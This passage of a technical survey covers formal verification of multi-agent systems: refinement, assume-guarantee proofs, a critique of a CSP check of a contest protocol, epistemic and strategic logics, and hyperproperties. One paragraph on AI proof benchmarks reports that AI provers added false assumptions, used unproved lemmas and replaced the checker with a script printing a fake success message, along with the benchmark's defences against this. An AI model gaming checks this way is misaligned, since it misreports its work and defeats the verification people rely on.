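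In TLA+, a refinement claim is a single implication, Concrete ⇒ Abstract, once the engineer has defined each abstract variable in terms of the concrete ones. Murat Demirbas, a co-author of *TLAPS-Bench*, points out on the blog muratbuffalo (2026) that engineers can prove this implication with the same tool as any other property, whereas in many other systems they first have to build support for refinement.

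### When no mapping exists

A system may refine its specification even when no function *f* maps its states to the specification's. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) gives an example in which the specification stores all the numbers it has received and the implementation stores only the largest. An observer who sees only the largest number cannot tell the two apart, but no function can recover all the numbers from their maximum. The same is true of an auctioneer agent that keeps only the highest bid when its specification keeps every bid.

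To remedy this, the prover adds a *history variable* to the implementation's model to record past inputs, which gives *f* the missing information. The variable must not influence any step, so the external behaviour stays the same.

The opposite problem arises when the specification makes a hidden choice earlier than the implementation does. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten arbitrary values in turn. The specification picks all ten before displaying any, but the implementation picks each one as it displays it. The prover adds a *prophecy variable* to the implementation, which predicts the later choices so that *f* can use them in advance. Every original run must remain possible with some correct prediction, or the proof would cover only part of the system's behaviour. Branching bisimulation would distinguish these two systems because one makes its choices earlier, but refinement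 mappings compare runs, so the timing of hidden choices makes no difference.

A mapping can also fail because the specification takes smaller steps than the implementation. Abadi and Lamport imagine two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The specification advances one second at a time and the implementation ten, so the specification takes 59 hidden steps between visible changes and the implementation takes only five. A mapping can turn a step into a stutter but cannot insert extra steps, so the prover must add an auxiliary variable that slows the implementation down.

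On Microsoft Research's page for *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalls that history variables were familiar by the mid-1980s, but Jim Saxe then found a simple example that they could not handle. Saxe devised a more complicated proof rule for it. Lamport invented prophecy variables so that the ordinary rule would still work.

Abadi and Lamport then proved that history and prophecy variables are enough under three conditions:

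- The liveness part of S₁ does not add any safety requirement of its own.
- For any finite stretch of external behaviour, S₂ has only finitely many possible hidden states.
- If S₂ forbids a complete run, one can tell from the run's external part together with some finite portion of the whole run.

When safety specifications are written in a suitable form, such a proof is always possible if the refinement holds. So if an engineer cannot find a mapping, either the claim is false or an auxiliary variable is missing. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result was possible for arbitrary liveness properties.

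### Proving each agent on assumptions about the others

An invariant over a whole system refers to every agent's variables, so the engineer may have to redo the proof when one agent changes. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides the proof by agent. For each agent, the engineer makes an assumption about the others, uses it to prove a guarantee about that agent's behaviour, and then shows that the others' guarantees imply the assumption. When an agent changes, only its own guarantee needs a new proof.

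If agent A's guarantee needs no assumption and agent B's relies only on A's, the argument is straightforward. But agents usually depend on each other, which makes the assumptions circular. Suppose A and B negotiate a price. Each opens with an offer between 0 and 100, and every later offer lies between the sender's last offer and the last one it received. A's offers stay between 0 and 100 if B's do, and vice versa.

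This circular argument is sound. If any offer fell outside the range, there would be a first one that did. If A sent it, all earlier offers from both agents were in the range, so A computed it from two numbers in the range and the result must be in the range too, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to B, so every offer is in the range.

The argument works because a violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment. It also requires each agent to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than the others keep theirs. If a single step could break two agents' guarantees at once, neither agent's proof would rule that step out.

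The same reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose each agent now waits for the other to make the first offer. A satisfies "if B eventually sends an offer, A eventually sends one", and B satisfies the corresponding statement about A. Both proofs are correct, but the agents wait for ever. The earlier induction doesn't apply because there is no moment at which the first violation occurs. Logically, G_A ⇒ G_B and G_B ⇒ G_A are both true when G_A and G_B are both false. The safety guarantee about the price range still holds because neither agent makes any offer.

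The usual way to remove the circularity is induction, here on the number of offers. If A makes its first offer without waiting for B, then B's first offer depends on A's first, A's second depends on B's first, and so on. Each offer depends only on earlier ones, so the exchange continues, provided that messages arrive.

When *n* agents run the same program, the engineer can prove the guarantee once for an arbitrary agent, assuming that all the others keep it. In Osman's open systems, the constraints each agent discloses can serve as its guarantee.

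### Compositional verification of agent systems

Catholijn Jonker, Jan Treur and their colleagues applied this division of labour to agent systems. Their largest published example among these works is *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation* (Brazier, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2004), in which one agent negotiates with many others to balance the load on an electricity supply. The verification has three levels. The proofs derive properties of the whole negotiation from properties of the individual agents, and each agent's properties from those of its subcomponents, such as the parts that reason or communicate. More standard methods can then verify the subcomponents.

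An invented protocol shows the form of such a proof. Suppose the electricity company's agent announces a reward for using less power, raises it by at least one unit in each round, and stops at a fixed ceiling, and that every customer's agent answers every announcement. The company can then always finish a round, and only finitely many rounds are possible, so the negotiation ends however many customers take part. A customer's agent always answers if its deciding component always reaches a decision and its communicating component always sends that decision on.

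Brazier and colleagues establish the logical connection between the levels, so their result about the whole system depends on the subcomponents behaving as stated. They argue that a strict negotiation protocol makes the analysis manageable by limiting what the agents can do, and they concede that designers of multi-agent systems hardly ever verify them.

In related work, *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2002) analyses pro-activeness and reactiveness, roughly an agent's ability to take the initiative and to respond to events. Engelfriet, Jonker and Treur formalise the method in *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Temporal Multi-Epistemic Logic*, using a logic that covers both time and what agents know.

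### What proof assistants have established

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Mendez and Kampik's marketplace shows that such work on agent systems was still at an early stage in 2025. They wanted two invariants: changing an item must not create or destroy items, and it must not create or destroy accounts. They proved only a theorem about the length of a list, using the proof assistant Lean.

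Mendez and Kampik used two definitions of list length. The simple recursive definition makes proofs easy, but on an ordinary computer it runs out of memory for its pending calls on a list of 10,000 elements. The second runs efficiently but is awkward to reason about. They proved the two equal, so they could use the first in proofs and the second in the running program, which reached about 4,000 transactions per second in its largest tests.

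Their theorem concerns the mediator's data and would hold even with no other agents present. They leave agents' reasoning loops for later work.

Proofs about protocols have advanced much further, mainly because AI now writes many of them. Zhou (January 2025) tried language models on TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, which breaks a proof into small obligations and sends them to automatic provers. The method worked on obligations of intermediate complexity but did poorly on harder theorems. By November 2026, according to Demirbas on muratbuffalo, AI could prove both Paxos, a classic protocol for reaching agreement among computers, and a version that tolerates malicious participants.

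*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes Reasonable's proof pipeline, which translates TLA+ models into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. An AI prover then works on one property at a time. It proved 3,094 of 5,160 usable translations. According to a muratbuffalo post about the paper (2026), it proved 304 of 809 liveness properties (38 per cent), compared with 64 per cent of the rest.

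Two of the eleven models that Strelbytska and colleagues tested solved all 40 tasks in a smaller evaluation. Ten of these tasks were about liveness, and the pipeline had already shown all 40 to be provable. The larger count also needs care, because the 16,459 original pairs come from only 2,734 TLA+ modules and most of the usable tasks are plain invariants. Nobody has proved that the translations mean the same as the TLA+ originals, and the tasks contain no executable code.

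Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing is ideal for language models because a checker rejects any invalid proof. This is right if the prover cannot alter the problem or the checker. Cheng and colleagues saw AI provers attempt both. One added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". The benchmark's software therefore keeps the formal model and the theorem read-only, traces every lemma that a proof uses, and repeats the final check on a clean copy of the tools.

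With these safeguards, TLAPS-Bench contains 265 properties from 95 TLA+ models. It supplies no helper lemmas or invariants, so the prover has to find them. Cheng and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on a harder set of 70 properties from 12 TLA+ models, which excluded properties that AI could already prove. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 of the 70, or 44.3 per cent, in at least one of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra proved 42.9 per cent. Both proved all 15 properties, including liveness properties, of a protocol that keeps processors' copies of memory consistent. For etcd, GPT-6.1 Sol proved that each term has at most one leader, but not that committed entries survive.

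Most failed attempts ended with incomplete proofs, because the AI had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its lemmas to the goal. The choice of invariant made a large difference on ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on queues, transactions and synchronisation but proved neither of two properties about leadership. GPT-6 Astra proved both with an invariant that treats both recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader. The invariant for the token lock similarly counts the token wherever it is.

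No model proved the only refinement property in the set. The property is that Wildfire, another protocol for keeping copies of memory consistent, refines the Alpha processor's memory rules. The proof has to match each value a processor reads to the write that produced it, and put concurrent operations in an order the rules permit. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the need for histories and an ordering, but completed only the case where no processor makes a request.

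## How a contest team's map-merging protocol was verified

In *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest*, Luckcuck and Cardoso (2021) used CSP to model a protocol that a team of agents had already used in competition. At the contest, research teams program agents that compete in a simulated world. Four teams entered in October 2019, each with ten agents on a grid of unknown size. The agents scored by collecting blocks from dispensers, joining them into prescribed shapes and delivering them on goal cells. According to the Multi-Agent Programming Contest's *The 2019 Contest*, the Liverpool Formidable Constructors (LFC), a team of three researchers including Cardoso, won with 22 points, and the runners-up scored 15.

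An agent in this world sees only cells within five steps. It does not know where it is on the grid, so it draws its own map with its starting cell as (0, 0). It can recognise a teammate but cannot tell which teammate it is seeing. Two agents therefore cannot share the position of a dispenser until they have identified each other and worked out how their coordinates relate.

Cardoso, Ferrando and Papacchini (2020), in *LFC*, explain how the team solved both problems. An agent that sees an unknown teammate asks all its teammates what they can see. Suppose A5 sees a teammate four cells to the east, and A3 reports one four cells to the west. A3 also reports a dispenser three cells west and two north of itself. If A3 is the teammate A5 sees, A5 should see that dispenser one cell east and two north. If everything in A5's view matches and no other reply fits, A5 concludes that it has met A3. Otherwise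 it tries again at the next step.

Converting the coordinates is then a matter of addition. Suppose A1 is at (3, 2) on its own map and sees A2 four cells to the east, at (7, 2). If A2 is at (−1, 5) on its own map, adding (8, −3) to any position on that map gives the matching position on A1's map.

### The messages and the two rules

Each map has a leader, which at the start is the agent that drew it. Suppose A1 has identified A2, and their leaders are L1 and L2. The merge then proceeds in five steps:

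1. A1 asks L1 to merge with A2.
2. L1 asks A2 for the name of its leader, and A2 names L2.
3. L1 drops the request unless it has priority over L2.
4. L1 asks L2 to confirm. L2 cancels if it no longer leads a map. Otherwise it confirms.
5. L1 adds L2's map to its own, tells L2 that the merge is complete and sends the new list of members to every agent in both groups. The agents from L2's group also receive the coordinate shift.

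The priority rule is needed because A2 will normally identify A1 as well, so both leaders may start a merge. Without the rule, each map could absorb the other. Luckcuck and Cardoso give priority to the agent with the lowest number, whereas the team's account uses the order of a list in which A2 may come before A1. The logic is the same if all agents use the same fixed list, because one could renumber the agents in that order.

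The cancellation rule handles the case where a third leader absorbs L2's map between steps 2 and 4. Without the rule, L1 would then merge with a map that L2 no longer controls. After a cancellation, the agents can try again at the next step of the simulation.

A leader handles one merge at a time, so other leaders may have to wait for its confirmation. These waits cannot form a circle, because a leader asks for confirmation only from leaders with lower priority. This argument holds for any number of agents.

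### From Jason plans to CSP processes

The team wrote its agents in JaCaMo, a platform that combines three tools. Jason is a language for belief–desire–intention agents, in which an incoming message triggers an event and the agent selects a plan to handle it. CArtAgO provides *artifacts*, objects in the environment that agents can use, and the team kept its maps in a shared artifact. Moise is for specifying the roles and rules of an organisation, but the team ran out of time to use it. The finished code had 5,414 lines of Jason and 1,369 lines of Java.

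One person, working part-time for about twelve months, translated the merging plans and their English description into CSP by hand. The resulting model is about 440 lines long, including comments, and is called LFC after the team. It represents each agent as two processes, an AGENT that requests merges and answers questions and a MAP_LEADER that negotiates the merges, and runs all the processes in parallel. MAP_LEADER processes communicate with one another and with AGENT processes, but AGENT processes never communicate directly with each other. Most events keep the names of the messages and plans they represent, which makes it easier to trace parts of the model back to the program.

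CSP has no variables, so a separate process stores the set of agents that each leader coordinates. When one leader absorbs another's map, the second leader's process keeps running but can only cancel further requests. The model omits the maps, and the event merge_maps marks when the real program would combine them.

Luckcuck and Cardoso included three agents, so that two could merge while a third interfered. This small system already has 1,597,190 states and 6,334,936 transitions.

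### Six scenarios

Luckcuck and Cardoso first checked whether the model behaved like the program. They stepped through the model by hand with Probe, a tool included in FDR, and then wrote six scenarios for which they knew the correct outcome, based on LFC's behaviour in the 2019 matches.

| Scenario | Events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 asks to merge with A2 | A2's map merges into A1's |
| 2 | A1 asks to merge with A2 | A2 cancels |
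| 3 | A2 asks to merge with A1 | Denied, because A2 lacks priority |
| 4a | A2 and then A1 ask to merge with A3. A1 succeeds first, and A3 tells A2 that its leader is now A1 | A2's request is denied, because A2 lacks priority |
| 4b | As in 4a, but A3 tells A2 that it is still its own leader | A3 cancels, because it no longer leads a map |
| 5 | A1 merges with A2. A3 then asks to merge with A2, which names A1 as its leader | Denied, because A3 lacks priority |

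For each scenario, FDR hid all the other events and confirmed that the model could perform the sequence. The checks took about a second each, so it was practical to repeat them after every change to the model. The University of Oxford's manual for FDR recommends this type of check for "simple unit tests" rather than as a specification.

The scenarios are the main evidence that the model matches the code, and they revealed mistakes during the model's development. But they show only that the model includes six kinds of run, not that it includes every run the program can produce.

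### Three exhaustive checks

FDR then searched the whole model for divergence in about three seconds and found none. Only hidden actions count towards a divergence, so the check would miss two leaders exchanging requests and refusals for ever if those messages were visible.

The second check took about nine seconds and established that the model is deterministic, meaning that after any given sequence of visible events, it cannot accept a particular next event in one run and refuse it in another. The merges can still happen in different orders.

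The third check concerns the goal of the protocol, a single map shared by all the agents. Luckcuck and Cardoso added an event, done, which a leader can perform once its set contains all three agents. They hid everything else and checked the refinement

LFC \ (all events except done) ⊑ □ₐ done.a → SKIP

in the failures-divergences model. The backslash is CSP's hiding operator. The process on the right offers a choice of which agent *a* reports done, and then terminates. The check passed in under five seconds. Luckcuck and Cardoso conclude that LFC cannot refuse done, and so cannot deadlock before all the maps have merged.

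This conclusion doesn't follow, because the refinement check is the wrong way round. FDR treats the process on the left as the specification and the one on the right as the implementation, as Cocotec's manual explains. The check therefore tests whether LFC allows everything the small process does, not the reverse. LFC would still pass if it could either merge all its maps or get stuck with two of them. At most, the result shows that the maps *can* all merge.

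To prove that they always do, one would put LFC on the right and, on the left, a process that requires some agent to report done but leaves open which one. Luckcuck and Cardoso list neither this check nor a separate one for deadlock, although FDR has a deadlock check built in. They also argue that reaching done shows the model obeys the priority and cancellation rules, but other runs could still break those rules even if one run succeeds. For the priority rule, one could check directly that A2 never absorbs A1's map.

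The successful result is also odd. For the refinement to hold, LFC must allow A2 and A3 to report done as well as A1, but under the priority rule only A1 can end up leading everyone. One possible explanation is that a leader that has lost its map still receives the full list of agents and can then report done. Another is that LFC, once its messages are hidden, can diverge before any agent reports done. CSP would then treat LFC as capable of any behaviour, and the check would pass whatever the protocol did. Luckcuck and Cardoso do not discuss either possibility.

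### What the model leaves out

LFC had ten agents in the contest. When Luckcuck and Cardoso added a fourth agent to their three-agent model, each scenario took 97 seconds longer on average. They did not compare times for the exhaustive checks, which used up the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory. A fourth agent matters because a merge can involve four different agents: two that meet and a separate leader for each. That case cannot arise among three agents, and no cut-off theorem shows that three are enough.

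The model starts after identification has succeeded. Identification depends on comparing what two agents see at the same simulation step. If a reply described an earlier step, an agent might pick the wrong teammate, and the protocol would combine two maps using the wrong shift. The model also leaves out the arithmetic, so FDR would return the same results if the program subtracted the shift instead of adding it. Updates to the shared artifact are omitted as well, so the model cannot reveal a mistake in how the program stores the merged map.

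Luckcuck and Cardoso assume that every agent eventually replies, but this may not hold in the Jason program. The model gives each agent two processes that can act independently, so an AGENT can report its leader while its MAP_LEADER is carrying out a merge. In the Jason program, a single agent does both jobs and runs the leader's plan without switching to other plans. If it could not answer questions during that plan, two leaders that asked each other for a name at the same moment would both wait forever. Whether this can happen depends on how Jason schedules an agent's reasoning, which the model does not represent.

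### The failures in the contest

LFC won seven of its nine rounds, drew one and lost one, but Luckcuck and Cardoso report many failures during the matches and write that the origin of most is still unknown. In the most troublesome one, the agent in charge of assembling blocks sometimes sent no action for several steps after delivering a structure. The team suspected recovery code it had added in the last few days and switched that code off after the first match, but the fault remained. When the agent did not recover, the team had to reconnect all ten agents, which erased everything they had learned, including their maps.

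Cardoso and colleagues could explain some other failures, including two that were unrelated to merging maps. In the round that LFC lost, one agent moved back and forth because an opponent was standing on its destination, and a random event later disabled the assembling agent.

The verification does not rule out the merging code as the cause of the unexplained failures. The FDR results apply to three agents that always reply, but the real team had an agent that sometimes fell silent for unknown reasons. If that agent also stopped answering messages, a leader could have waited for it indefinitely. The results give the team reason to believe that the message exchange can produce a shared map and that it handles six familiar situations correctly. The team would have to examine the running program to find out why the agent fell silent.

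The protocol was used again in the next contest, where teams had 15, 30 and 50 agents in successive rounds. Cardoso, Papacchini and colleagues (2021), in *MLFC*, present the verification as a way to gain confidence that the protocol would work with more agents, although the model still had three. Their new team won only one of its six rounds on the first day. The agents used a separate planning program to find routes, and when many of them called it at once, some missed the four-second deadline for sending an action and usually stopped responding. The only remedy was to restart the whole team, which then had to explore the grid from scratch. On the second day the team won all six rounds with the same code, because it could reuse routes saved on the first day instead of calling the planner.

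## Properties that visible events do not capture

Trace refinement and invariants check each run of a system on its own, but some requirements on agents can only be checked by comparing a run with others that could have happened instead. In the marketplace, for example, a buyer should not pay without knowing that the item is still for sale. The seller should be able to withdraw an advertisement whatever the other agents do. If the seller has a secret minimum price, nobody should be able to work it out from the advertisements.

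### What an agent knows

An agent's program may have no variable for what the agent knows, so a definition of knowledge has to use other parts of the model. The usual basis is an *interpreted system*, a transition system built from agents. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, and a protocol that gives the actions allowed in each local state. An agent's next local state depends on its current one and on the actions all the agents take at that moment. The environment counts as another agent, and a global state consists of one local state for each agent. Two global states look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both.

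Agent *i* knows φ in a global state, written K_i φ, if φ holds in every reachable global state that looks the same to *i*. The actual state is one of these, so whatever an agent knows is true, whereas a BDI agent's beliefs can be false. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, calls this a very strong notion of knowledge. An agent knows every logical truth, and it knows what it does and doesn't know. The definition covers everything that follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent draws the conclusion.

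Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, give the example of a sender that transmits one bit over a channel that can lose messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it keeps sending acknowledgements. One requirement is

AG((recack ∧ bit0) → K_Sender K_Receiver bit0)

where AG means "in every reachable state". It reads: whenever the sender has an acknowledgement and the bit is 0, the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0.

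If the bit is 0, the two agents can be in three states, leaving aside the channel. In *waiting*, nothing has arrived. In *received*, only the bit has arrived. In *acknowledged*, the receiver has the bit and the sender has an acknowledgement. The sender cannot tell *waiting* from *received*, and the receiver cannot tell *received* from *acknowledged*. The formula is true in *acknowledged* because the sender can tell that state from the other two and the receiver has the bit in it.

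The receiver, however, never knows that the sender knows this. In *acknowledged*, the receiver cannot rule out *received*. In *received*, the sender cannot rule out *waiting*, where the receiver does not know the bit. The bit is therefore not *common knowledge*, which would require that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Lomuscio and colleagues note that agents cannot obtain common knowledge over a faulty channel.

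The same operator can state what an agent must not learn. In the dining cryptographers protocol, a group at a restaurant wants to find out whether one of them has paid the bill or their employer has, without revealing which of them paid. Each pair of neighbours shares a coin toss that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins in view agree, and a cryptographer who has paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid. For cryptographer 1, the requirement is

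AG((announced ∧ ¬paid₁) → K₁(no cryptographer paid) ∨ (K₁(another cryptographer paid) ∧ ¬K₁ paid₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬K₁ paidₙ))

Suppose there are three cryptographers and cryptographer 2 paid. Cryptographer 1 cannot see the coin that cryptographers 2 and 3 share. If that coin had landed the other way and cryptographer 3 had paid, all the announcements would have been the same. Cryptographer 1 cannot tell who paid only because the system allows this other run, so inspecting a single run cannot establish anonymity.

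### What a group can bring about

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) has formulas of the form ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ, which means that the agents in the group Γ have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the agents outside Γ do. A strategy specifies what each agent in the group does in each state. With G in place of F, the strategy keeps φ true for ever. If Γ contains every agent, including the environment, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ means only that φ can eventually become true.

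Traces alone do not determine whether an agent can guarantee an outcome. De Nicola's three vending machines have the same traces, but ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F coffee (the customer can ensure that they eventually get coffee) is true only of the machine that lets the customer choose after paying.

Lomuscio and colleagues apply the logic to a puzzle in which a general, Tian Ji, races three horses against a king's three. Each man has a fast, a medium and a slow horse. The king's horse wins any race between two of the same class, but Tian Ji's fast horse beats the king's medium one, and his medium horse beats the king's slow one. The king runs his horses from fastest to slowest. The formula ⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩F win is true because Tian Ji can win two of the three races by running his slow horse first, then his fast one, then his medium one.

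"Whatever the others do" covers only the actions that the other agents' protocols allow. If the model let the king run his horses in any order, he could race each one against the general's horse of the same class and win every race, so the formula would be false.

Strategies must also be restricted to depend only on what the agent can observe. Suppose the environment chooses a bit and hides it from agent *a*, which must then name it. Let s₀ and s₁ be the states after the environment chooses 0 and 1. Evaluated at the start, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F correct means that the agent can ensure it names the bit correctly. If a strategy may depend on the whole global state, this claim is true, because the agent can say 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₁. No real agent could follow this strategy, since the two states look the same to it.

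A *uniform* strategy chooses the same action in all states that look the same to the agent. The only uniform strategies here are always saying 0 and always saying 1. Each fails if the environment picks the other bit, so the claim is false if the agent must use a uniform strategy.

The answer can also change once the environment has picked a value. In s₁, where it has picked 1, the uniform strategy of always saying 1 succeeds, although the agent has no reason to choose it. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann et al., 2026) distinguishes two readings. On the *objective* reading, a strategy only has to succeed from the current state, so the agent can win in s₁. On the *subjective* reading, the same strategy must succeed from every state the agent considers possible, so the agent cannot win there. The subjective reading is closer to what people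 usually mean when they say an agent can do something.

### How MCMAS checks knowledge and ability

MCMAS, the model checker that Lomuscio and colleagues built, takes a description of each agent's variables, actions, protocol and state changes. It represents each state by the values of a list of true-or-false variables, and a set of states by a Boolean formula that is true for exactly those states. It stores each formula as a *binary decision diagram*, a decision tree with duplicate parts merged and tests that don't affect the result removed. For the formula ¬x₁ ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃), the full tree has 15 nodes and the diagram has five.

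To find where agent *i* knows φ, MCMAS takes the states where φ is false and deletes every variable outside *i*'s local state from their diagram. The result describes all the states that *i* cannot distinguish from one where φ is false. Agent *i* knows φ in the remaining reachable states.

For ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ, MCMAS starts with the set of states where φ is true. It then adds every state in which the group has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the others do, and repeats this until the set stops growing. In the hidden-bit game, it first adds s₀, where saying 0 works, and s₁, where saying 1 works. It then adds the starting state, since both of the environment's choices lead into the set. By this calculation, the agent can name the bit.

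This is the default behaviour, and Lomuscio and colleagues acknowledge that it lets agents "guess". To find out what agents can enforce, an engineer has to switch on the *-uniform* option. MCMAS then generates the versions of the model in which each agent always acts the same way in the same local state, and checks whether the formula holds in any of them. There can be many versions, because an agent with 20 local states and two possible actions in each has 2²⁰, or about a million, uniform strategies.

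Formulas about knowledge are often quick to check. MCMAS verified the anonymity requirement for 60 cryptographers in 14 seconds. MCK, an older checker, needed 13 hours for 20 cryptographers and did not finish within a day for 30. Lomuscio and colleagues also describe a model of a software procurement contract with about a million reachable states. MCMAS can show within seconds that a client who keeps to the contract always knows that either the system is correctly installed or a penalty will apply to a third party. Performance depends heavily on the order in which the diagrams test their variables. A version of the horse race with 40 horses took under four minutes with one ordering and more than 24 hours with another.

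Reasoning about strategies takes even more computation. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extended the tool to *strategy logic*, which names strategies so that a formula can refer to the same one in several places. Such a formula can express that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone. The paper's model of 17 cryptographers has 1.74 × 10²⁴ possible states, of which about 9.4 million are reachable. The tool found the reachable states in ten seconds and then checked a knowledge formula in 0.13 seconds. A version of the formula that ranges over all the agents' strategies took 768 seconds, because the diagrams had to store combinations of states and strategies.

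In another test, the tool had to find a fair protocol for dividing a cake between two agents. It succeeded for a cake of two units. With three units, the model has only 29 reachable states, but the diagrams grew to around a billion nodes and the check failed. The number of states, which usually determines whether model checking is feasible, is a poor guide once strategies are involved.

### Limited information and memory

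Uniform strategies are also harder to find in theory. If strategies may use the whole global state, the time to check an ATL formula grows polynomially with the number of states. For uniform strategies without memory, the problem is complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP questions, such as whether some uniform strategy achieves a given goal. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that the problem is hard in practice too, because the simple method of growing a set of winning states no longer works. Whether an action is good in one state depends on how it turns out in all the others that look the same.

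A strategy without memory can use only the agent's current local state. Agents that remember everything they have observed have *perfect recall*, and if their information is imperfect, no algorithm can decide every ATL formula about them. Researchers cited this result from unpublished work for years before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, they construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. A third agent's choices split the game into many possible histories, which together represent the cells of the machine's tape. Some neighbouring histories look the same to agent 1 and others to agent 2. An agent must act identically in histories it cannot tell apart, which carries information from one cell to the next.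 An algorithm that could decide every ATL formula about such agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Limiting memory to a fixed size avoids this. Vester (2013) shows in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* that the problem is then Δ₂P-complete, as it is without memory. If each agent's memory must be finite but can be any size, the problem is still undecidable for three or more agents.

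Most of these results measure difficulty by the number of states. But engineers give a model checker a short description of the system, and *n* Boolean variables can describe 2ⁿ states. He and colleagues measure difficulty by the length of this description, for input languages like that of MCMAS. They correct an earlier result for uniform strategies that had placed the problem in a complexity class now thought too low.

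| What a strategy may depend on | Relative to the number of states | Relative to the length of the description |
|---|---|---|
| The whole global state | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| The agent's current local state | Δ₂P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Everything the agent has observed | undecidable | undecidable |

EXP-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. P^NEXP is the counterpart of Δ₂P one exponential level higher.

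The easier check is still useful for agents with limited information because, as *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) points out, it gives an upper bound on what they can do. If a group cannot reach its goal even when it sees everything, it cannot do so when it sees less. A positive answer may not hold for agents with limited information, as in the hidden-bit example.

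### Refinement can leak a secret

Suppose a system holds a secret bit *h*, and its specification lets it output either 0 or 1. The allowed runs, written as pairs of secret and output, are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Someone who sees only the output learns nothing about *h*, because each output is possible with each secret.

An implementation that always outputs *h* has only the runs (0,0) and (1,1). The specification allows both, so the implementation refines it, but anyone who sees the output learns the secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use nearly the same example in *Hyperproperties*. Refinement treats the specification's free choice of output as permission for the implementer to pick either one, but secrecy here depends on both outputs remaining possible.

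A stricter set of allowed runs would not help. A system that always outputs 0 is safe, and its runs are (0,0) and (1,0). A system that always outputs 1 is also safe, and its runs are (0,1) and (1,1). Any set of allowed runs that accepts both systems contains all four runs, so it also accepts the leaking system.

The dining cryptographers protocol is vulnerable in the same way. If the coin that cryptographer 1 cannot see always lands heads, perhaps because of a faulty random number generator, the protocol still allows every run. But cryptographer 1 can now work out what each of the others should have announced, and therefore who paid.

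Correct code can also cause the problem. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program that has one secret variable, two public ones, and a stack shared by several threads. If each stack operation happens in a single step, no scheduler can force a public variable to equal the secret one. The program loses this guarantee when a published concurrent stack replaces the single-step one, even though the concurrent stack refines it. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) lists a 1989 paper by Jacob among the first to demonstrate such a failure.

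### Hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider introduced *hyperproperties* to cover such requirements in general. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of them. The main examples are secrecy requirements such as *noninterference*, which requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets would change nothing that other users see. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run may be acceptable if enough others are fast.

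Refinement removes runs, so it preserves exactly those hyperproperties that removing runs can never violate. One is *observational determinism*, which requires runs that start out looking the same to a public observer to keep looking the same. The system that always outputs 0 satisfies it, and so does every refinement of that system. However, observational determinism forbids all visible free choice, including harmless variation in the order in which a scheduler runs the agents. The specification that may output either bit therefore does not satisfy it.

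*Generalized noninterference* allows free choice. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. The specification with four runs meets this requirement. The leaking implementation doesn't, because it has no run that combines the secret 0 with the output 1. Refinement can therefore break generalized noninterference, so an engineer who relies on the property has to check it again for the implementation.

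Another remedy is to place stricter requirements on refinement. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) uses two conditions on single steps that together imply noninterference. Roughly, a step that involves secrets must not change what an observer sees, and two states that look the same to an observer must still look the same after the same step. A refinement preserves security if the implementation meets each condition that the specification meets.

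Ordinary tools can check some hyperproperties by *self-composition*, which runs several copies of a system side by side. Two runs are enough to show a violation of observational determinism, so an engineer can model two copies with the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and check the invariant that their outputs agree. Clarkson and Schneider prove that self-composition works whenever some fixed number *k* of finite runs is enough to expose any violation. The copies add to the state explosion as extra agents would. The theorem does not cover generalized noninterference, because a violation is the absence of a run, which no finite set of runs can show.

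Uniform strategies also involve comparing runs, since an agent must act the same way in any two runs it cannot tell apart. In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) make this connection exact by showing how to translate in both directions between a logic for strategies under imperfect information and a logic for strategies and hyperproperties, provided that formulas do not nest claims about strategies inside claims about time.

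### What TLA+ cannot express directly

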